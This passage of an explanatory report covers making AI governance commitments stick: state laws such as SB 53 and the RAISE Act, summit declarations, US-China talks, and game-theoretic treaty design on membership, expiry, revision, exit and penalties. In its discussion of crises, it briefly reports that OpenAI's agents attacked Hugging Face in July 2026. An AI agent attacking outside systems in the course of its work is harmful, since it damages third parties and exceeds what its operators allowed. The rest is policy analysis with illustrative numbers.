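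Several states moved in the opposite direction. California's governor vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. According to WXXI News, the act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315.

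SB 53 makes part of a company's pledge legally binding, but the company still writes the pledge and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for ignoring its current framework, but not simply for adopting a weaker one. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

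States can also weaken AI laws before they take effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before signing.

The US federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Companies that dislike following several sets of rules may prefer a single federal law, which could be stricter or looser than the state laws depending on what Congress puts in it.

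State AI laws are more stable than the 2023 executive order was. A new president who opposes them cannot revoke them, and the California and New York legislatures would each have to repeal their own. But an act of Congress could override all of them at once.

### Why a government cannot easily bind its successor

Elections make time inconsistency worse because they can also change who is in power and what goals the government has. A president can revoke a predecessor's orders, and a legislature can generally repeal its predecessors' laws. Democracies allow this by design, since voters could not change policy if an outgoing government could lock it in.

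A government can make an AI rule harder to reverse by requiring more consent to reverse it. Suppose each election has a 40% chance of producing a president who wants to scrap the rule. If the rule is an executive order, the chance that a president has scrapped it after three elections is 78%. If it is a law, the president also needs the support of Congress. If the chance of getting that support is 30%, the risk of repeal falls to 12% per election and 32% over three elections.

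These numbers are invented, but they show how much the form of a promise can matter to the other parties. They also suggest that an ordinary law may not be enough to reassure a cautious rival, such as the one in Patell and Guest's example, which tolerates at most a 10% chance of reversal.

International agreements have the same weakness. President Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the deal was far more effective than many other efforts against nuclear proliferation and that Iran mostly complied. It still failed because one party's government changed. Senate approval might have helped, but it would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in the deal. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet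 Union, and President George W. Bush still withdrew from it in 2002.

A government that fully succeeded in binding its successor might also leave it with an obsolete rule. This is much less of a worry for a promise not to attack a rival's data centres than for a compute threshold.

### What governments promised at the summits

Between states, the most visible texts have come from a series of AI summits.

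| Summit | Main promise | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Work together to understand the risks of frontier AI, and meet again | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Work towards identifying thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
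| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

None of these texts is legally binding. Governments came closest to discussing a limit at Seoul, but China did not join. The United States and China both signed again at New Delhi, mainly because the declaration contained little that either had reason to refuse. Four summits are too few to show that less demanding texts attract more support, and each government had its own reasons for signing or declining. Britain, for example, complained that the Paris text had too little on national security. Still, the list of signatories is a poor measure of progress unless you also look at what they signed.

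The subject of the meetings also changed. Leicht thinks Britain's plan for a lasting series of safety summits failed because too many other participants began to care about AI and stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety, until France dropped that focus entirely. This is a little like the slide in Gieczewski's model of changing membership. The host also changed each time, and the host has much control over the draft.

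The international statements contain no duties that stay in force until the signatories replace them, so nothing in the texts slows revision. If the Bletchley declaration had contained such duties, a country that cared about them could have defended them in Paris. Instead, each meeting began with a new document. Gridlock is therefore unlikely, because governments can always write another statement, but they can also abandon an old promise without repealing it.

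### The dialogue between the United States and China

Officials from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not become regular.

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

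A channel for discussing incidents is one of the easier arrangements for rivals to maintain, because both benefit if it prevents a misunderstanding. It could also support a more ambitious agreement later, because a government that can explain an incident to its rival may avoid some of the false alarms that, in Gan's model, shorten the pause two countries can sustain. However, a government that is cheating would use the same channel to offer an innocent explanation.

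Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what a country may build, as Plan A would.

### Whether there is a deal to be made

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that binding international coordination on many aspects of AI is currently close to impossible and that better summits cannot fix this. In the researchers' view, the United States can regulate its companies at home and gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Countries without frontier AI of their own depend on access to American or Chinese technology and are less willing to accept strict rules.

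The researchers expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new rules for banks. Governments in a crisis will use whatever is available, so the researchers want them to prepare treaty texts, emergency powers for national AI safety institutes and diplomatic back-channels in advance.

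The gridlock model partly supports this view, because larger shocks more often push both parties in the same direction. But a government that expects the alarm to fade may still refuse a rule it could not undo later.

Leicht agrees that agreements are more likely after a crisis, but he criticises many researchers for treating international AI governance as a coordination problem, in which a well-designed arrangement could in principle satisfy everyone. He doubts that such an arrangement exists today, because no major AI power has a real incentive to promote a solution that the others could accept. His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Years of reasonable argument had not stopped the naval arms race, and the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

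If he is right, much AI diplomacy is also stuck because no deal yet would benefit all parties, not because of a commitment problem. Inspections and penalties can only protect such a deal once it exists. Before designing enforcement, a negotiator should therefore ask whether each government would sign if it were certain that the others would comply. If any government would not, the negotiator has to change what the deal offers, or wait.

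Leicht's other argument does describe a commitment problem. He expects governments' views of AI to keep changing while they negotiate, so a compromise they all accept today may no longer suit any of them by the time they sign. He points to the AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once heads of government started to see AI as an economic and security issue. Agreements that officials had already reached were then worth little. The Omnibus fits this account, since the EU reopened the law before its main duties took effect.

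The two analyses differ most in what they expect after a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues hope for rapid, binding and international change. Leicht expects many small, transactional deals on whatever has just gone wrong, and warns that rushed deals can be bad ones, as the Treaty of Versailles was. The events of 2026 look more like Leicht's version so far. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September there was a voluntary White House document and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. It is unclear whether the attack caused either of them. The attack also did far less harm than the disasters Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, so it is weak evidence of what would follow a real catastrophe.

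Three years is too short to tell which kind of government commitment lasts. The revocation of Biden's order showed that one election can end an executive policy. No frontier AI law has faced a comparable test, because SB 53 took effect only in 2026 and no later governor or legislature has had the chance to repeal it. The summits provide little evidence about compliance, since a government could keep most of its promises by attending the next one. The AI Act's general-purpose rules will be a better test once the Commission wants to restrict a powerful model and its developer objects. The high-risk rules will be tested in December 2027, when Europe either applies the postponed duties or postpones them again.

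## Choosing the terms for joining, revising, expiry and exit

The drafters of an AI agreement can choose terms that make these failures less likely, but a term that solves one commitment problem often makes another worse. For example, a reluctant country may accept a strict rule if the rule has an end date, but every country then knows when to be ready to race.

### Getting enough countries to join

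Suppose six countries could each limit their development of dangerous AI. Each country that does so loses 2.5, but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If only one country limits development, it has a net loss of 1.5. If all six do, each has a net gain of 3.5.

The economist Scott Barrett studied problems like this one, in which countries first decide whether to join and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. With these invented numbers, only a coalition of three is stable.

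| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Does the coalition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5 | No |

If one of three members leaves, the other two would be worse off continuing their restraint, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. In a larger coalition, the others would continue after one member left, so the leaver would save 2.5 and lose only 1. The three outsiders don't want to join either, since each gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 as the fourth member. The six countries together gain 10.5, half of what they could have gained.

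If restraint cost less, the coalition would be smaller. At a cost of 1.5, only two countries join and achieve a third of the possible gain. At a cost of 4.5, five join and achieve 83% of it, but the possible gain is much smaller. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reports that at most three countries take part in standard climate models. Real environmental agreements have 25 members on average, so these models clearly leave something out.

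A minimum-membership clause is one possible remedy. If the agreement takes effect only once all six countries have joined, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 5. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which such clauses worked very well when the best outcome required every player to join. When the best outcome required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would free-ride.

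The members also have to stick to the clause. If five countries join and the sixth holds out, the five would get 2.5 each by going ahead anyway, so the sixth may expect them to waive the clause. They are less likely to waive it if the missing country could undo everyone else's restraint. The clause would therefore be believable if the country holding out were the United States or China, but not if it were a state with little computing power.

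### Why countries stop investing before new talks

Suppose a country can build a secure data centre that makes it cheaper to comply with the agreement. The data centre costs 6, lasts five years and saves its owner 2 a year. If the agreement has five years left, the owner saves 10, so the data centre is worth building. But at the next talks, the other countries will probably ask for the deepest cuts from whoever can make them most cheaply. If the six countries in effect share the savings equally from then on, the owner keeps only a third of a unit per year. With two years left before the talks, the owner would save 2 × 2 + 3 × ⅓ = 5, which is less than the cost, so nobody builds it.

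Economists call this the hold-up problem. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that if climate commitments last only a few years, countries may invest less in green technology than they would have without an agreement.

One response is to write the investments into the agreement. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that this can backfire, because the hold-up problem also gives countries a reason to join. In their model, the members choose how long the agreement will last after they see who has joined. If the agreement covers both emissions and investment, at most three countries join, however patient they are. If it covers only emissions, a country that considers staying out has to expect the following:

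1. The others assume that it will join next time, so they sign a short agreement instead of locking in a smaller coalition.
2. With new talks so close, they invest very little. If ten countries were supposed to join, each member ends the period with a tenth of the green technology it would have had under a long agreement among all ten.
3. This raises later emissions, which also hurts the country that stayed out.

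The country may therefore prefer to join. If everyone does, they sign a long agreement and the hold-up never happens.

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives formulas for the largest coalition this can support. That size depends on how steeply the cost of green technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Relative cost of technology | Largest possible coalition |
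|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |

If technology is very expensive, countries would invest little anyway, so the threat of a short agreement is weak. If it is very cheap, underinvestment hurts members so much that they would rather sign a long agreement with a smaller group.

The result depends on fairly demanding conditions. If the countries fix the agreement's length before anyone joins, the limit of three applies again. Small coalitions also remain possible, so a large one forms only if countries expect it to, and Harstad suggests that announcing a target size might help. Eichner and Kollenbach show that large coalitions become impossible if countries have a technology that is cheap enough and quick to install, because the hold-up then does little damage. In a calibrated model, Eichner found the largest stable coalition when the contract covered research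 as well as emissions but was still incomplete.

For AI, the argument applies only to investments that make restraint easier, such as safety research or monitoring equipment. Leaving chip production out of an agreement would be dangerous, because a country that builds more chips before the talks can race sooner and demand more. The threat of a short agreement is also less attractive when it means everyone does less safety work.

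### What should happen on the expiry date

A sunset clause gives a reluctant government a guaranteed way out. Dziuda and Loeper compared a fixed default with an endogenous one, where each agreement becomes the default for the next negotiation. They found that under mild conditions the parties' total payoff is higher with a fixed default. They interpret the fixed default as an automatic sunset clause, since each new agreement lasts one period and the original default then returns.

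The table shows how large the difference can be for the two governments in the gridlock example. It gives their combined average gain per period, compared with always having the lax rule, at a discount factor of 0.9. As before, b is each government's distance from the midpoint between them.

| | b = 0.25 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule applies exactly when it benefits them in total | 0.500 | 0.500 |
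| Fixed default | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Last agreement stays in force | 0.428 | 0 |

Either the lax or the strict rule can be the fixed default without changing these totals, but the choice affects how much each government gets. With b = 0.25, a lax default gives the cautious government 0.33 and the permissive government 0.14. A strict default gives the cautious government 0.39 and the permissive government 0.08.

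A sunset clause can restore a strict rule when it takes effect. For example, the parties could agree to relax a strict limit for a year, after which it would return unless they renewed the exception. Harstad makes a similar case in climate policy. He thinks it would be better to keep very tight emission caps as the default and let countries negotiate looser ones when the time comes than to let commitments expire. A country that had not invested in green technology would do badly under the default, so it would have a reason to invest, which also reduces the hold-up problem. However, it is difficult to get the permissive government to sign such an agreement.

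If an agreement expires unless the parties renew it, late talks can be enough to end it. Suppose each renewal has a 5% chance of missing its deadline, whatever the parties want. The chance of at least one lapse in ten years is then about 40% with annual renewals and about 10% with renewals every five years. The welfare comparison also leaves out the harm that a lapse might do to anyone other than the two governments, because it includes only what those governments want.

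Developers may also start racing before the agreement expires. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that companies confident the agreement will end could spend the time before expiry preparing to speed up, and that the date gives lobbyists something to organise around. The parties might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

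Expiry weakens deterrence as well, because a party that cheats loses little if cooperation was about to end anyway. Suppose the repeated game has payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 for racing, a discount factor of 0.9, and breaches that everyone sees after one period. If the agreement comes up for renewal every period, the parties keep their promises only when the chance of renewal is at least 56% each time. If they face a single renewal, after which the agreement becomes permanent, 11% is enough. Gan's fixed end date had the opposite effect because a party that cheated late didn't have time to catch up. A fixed end date therefore works better for a pause that takes months to overturn than for a promise that someone can profitably break in a day.

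In Harstad's model, an agreement should be shorter if the future is more uncertain and longer if the hold-up problem is more severe. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period was five years and its second was eight, and countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years. AI is probably harder to predict than the climate over such periods, which favours short terms, but with a strict default.

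### Revising the rules without starting again

Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten a rule without letting the old one lapse. The protocol has a special procedure for adjusting limits on chemicals it already covers.

1. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years.
2. A country proposes an adjustment, such as an earlier date for ending production.
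3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every party six months after the official notice, and no country has to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992, the parties had agreed to end nearly all of that use by 1996.

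An AI agreement could use adjustments to lower a compute threshold and keep amendments for new kinds of restrictions. This would reduce drift by inaction, because one government could not block an update. But the double majority would be less effective for AI. If the states with frontier developers voted as a separate group, that group might contain only the United States and China. A majority would then require both, so either could block an update.

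When nobody can outvote the reluctant party, the others may have to offer it a rule that is easy to repeal. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, explain why two governments may then choose a measure that is worse for both. Suppose the governments can require either careful testing of dangerous models or a flat six-month delay for every new model. The table uses invented numbers to show what each government gains compared with having no rule.

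| | Cautious government | Permissive government |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, in an alarming year | 5 | 1 |
| Delay, in an alarming year | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Testing, in a calm year | 1 | −3 |
| Delay, in a calm year | −0.5 | −3.2 |

Both governments always prefer testing to the delay. This year is alarming, and next year, the last in the example, has a 50% chance of being calm. If the permissive government accepts testing, it gains 1 now. But if next year is calm, the cautious government would refuse to repeal the tests, and the permissive government would lose 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, which is more than the gain of 1, so the permissive government rejects testing.

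The delay is easier to remove because in a calm year the cautious government dislikes it too. Whoever makes the next offer decides whether testing or no rule replaces it. If each government is equally likely to make that offer, the permissive one's expected loss falls to 0.675, less than the 0.8 it gains now, so it accepts. The cautious government also does much better than it would with no rule. If next year is alarming again, both governments will choose testing regardless of what they did this year.

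Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some American Republicans blocked market-based climate policy and got clumsier regulation of power plants instead. They quote a conservative commentator who feared that a carbon tax would be "a one-way door". The mechanism works best when conditions change often and the parties are moderately far apart, because similar parties don't need it and very different ones would disagree about repealing either measure. A sunset clause could sometimes achieve the same result with fewer drawbacks.

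If an AI agreement is easy to repeal, members might repeal it after a year without incidents, even though models may still be becoming more dangerous.

### Leaving the agreement

Finke compares the exit terms of eight precedents, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol as one. None of the eight specifies how to tell when the danger has passed and the whole treaty can end. Most of the terms concern a single country leaving.

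| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (nuclear arms, 1991) | 15 years, renewable for 5 | 6 months | Later agreements took its place |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | 25 years, later indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal twice |
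| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left, but members have accused each other of breaches |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States gave notice twice |
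| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.

The ABM Treaty and the NPT both let a country leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other party under the ABM Treaty, and to all the other parties and the UN Security Council under the NPT. The United States followed the ABM procedure, giving notice in December 2001, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and leaving six months later. Russia objected, but the withdrawal was legal.

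In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many other members do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In both cases the exit clause gave other members some warning but did not keep a determined country in the treaty.

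Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen, even if interested parties try to manipulate it;
- preservation of sovereignty, or whether states keep a plausible way out;
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

Finke suggests roughly the same order of importance. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is better evidence of that, though it is harder to verify. The absence of AI incidents is easy enough to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

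Finke recommends leaving the conditions for revising an agreement until later, since nobody can yet write good ones. In Finke's example, the NATO countries and China would sign a five-year cap on the computing power used for training. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

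The weak point is that the cap ends if the talks fail, which favours any country that wants to race. Finke mentions letting a subset of the signatories approve the conditions, which would help if the subset excluded that country. Keeping the cap in force until the parties replaced it would favour a country that never wanted to relax it. The fixed five-year term would also rule out Battaglini and Harstad's way of attracting members, which requires the term's length to depend on who joins.

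A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started would be free to act by the time the outsider was ready. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and would have to be shorter if construction became faster. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

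The notice period gives the countries that stay time to restart their own programmes. Four months should be enough if restarting takes one or two months, as in the less favourable versions of Gan's model. But the notice period doesn't protect against a country that starts in secret and gives notice only when inspectors are about to find out.

### How large the penalties should be

A larger fine deters cheating, but it also makes membership riskier for an honest country. Suppose a country gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying, as before. Inspectors catch and fine half of all cheats, but they also wrongly fine 5% of honest countries. A fine F deters cheating if

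5 − 0.5F ≤ 3 − 0.05F,

so it has to be at least 4.4. An honest country expects to lose 0.05F to mistakes. If staying out is worth 2.5 because the others will go ahead without it, the country joins only if the fine is at most 10.

| Cheats fined | Honest countries fined | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine an honest country accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4.1 | 50 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 10 |
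| 50% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 10% | 13.3 | 5 |

In the last row, no fine is both large enough to deter violations and small enough for countries to accept. Better inspections then help more than tougher penalties, because they lower the minimum fine that deters violations and raise the maximum fine that countries will accept.

A country may also worry that it will have to break the agreement later, for instance after an election. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of this, the expected fine is 0.88 when the full fine is 4.4, which is more than the 0.5 it gains by joining. So a fine can keep out countries that intend to comply.

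Climate policy has tried both approaches. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but only 37 countries committed to reduce emissions, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. The Paris Agreement has no fines for missing a target and includes nearly every country, but by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the plans due in February. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) links this change in enforcement and participation to how countries negotiated the two agreements. The agreements also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the penalties mattered.

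A government may also promise a lot because the penalties are weak. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that leaders who face re-election tend to negotiate overambitious treaties that countries may not fully carry out. It's therefore a bad sign if a government accepts strict limits quickly but resists every penalty.

Members can ease the trade-off by also penalizing countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol restricts its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. In the six-country example, a penalty of 1.5 for outsiders would be enough to keep all six in the agreement. For AI, members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would work best against countries that can't make their own, and members would have to resist the temptation to sell anyway.

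### Matching the terms to the problems

The terms below work better in combination, since a fine is of little use against a country that can leave the next day.

| Commitment problem | Term that may help | What it costs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries prefer to let others show restraint | Minimum membership, and limits on trade with outsiders | One important country can delay the start | Members waive the minimum or sell chips to outsiders |
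| Cheating pays | A fine or deposit that the other parties want to collect | Honest countries may refuse to join | Parties excuse a proven breach |
| A party expects to grow weaker | Gradual changes, with a deposit from the party that is gaining power | The stronger party gives up some of its advantage | The weaker party prepares to race or attack |
| Parties block changes that all of them want today | A fixed, strict default, or a measure that is easy to repeal | The default may be too strict, or the measure inefficient | Governments call for a change in public and vote against it |
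| The text stays the same while AI changes | Adjustments by a large majority after expert review | Outvoted countries may leave | Dangerous models fall below the threshold |
| One party gains control through revisions | Separate the power to propose changes from the power to veto them | Revisions take longer | The same party gains from every revision |
| Parties underinvest or prepare to race before expiry | Long terms, with talks on the next one well before the date | The parties may be stuck with a mistake | Safety spending falls or chip stockpiles grow as the date approaches |
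| A party leaves suddenly | A notice period and a duty to give reasons | Members respond more slowly to an outside threat | A party builds up computing power without an explanation |
| Monitoring becomes too costly during a long pause | An end date or a review before that point, and limits on new chips | The pause may end before AI is safe | Inspectors need longer to find a breach than a cheat needs to catch up |
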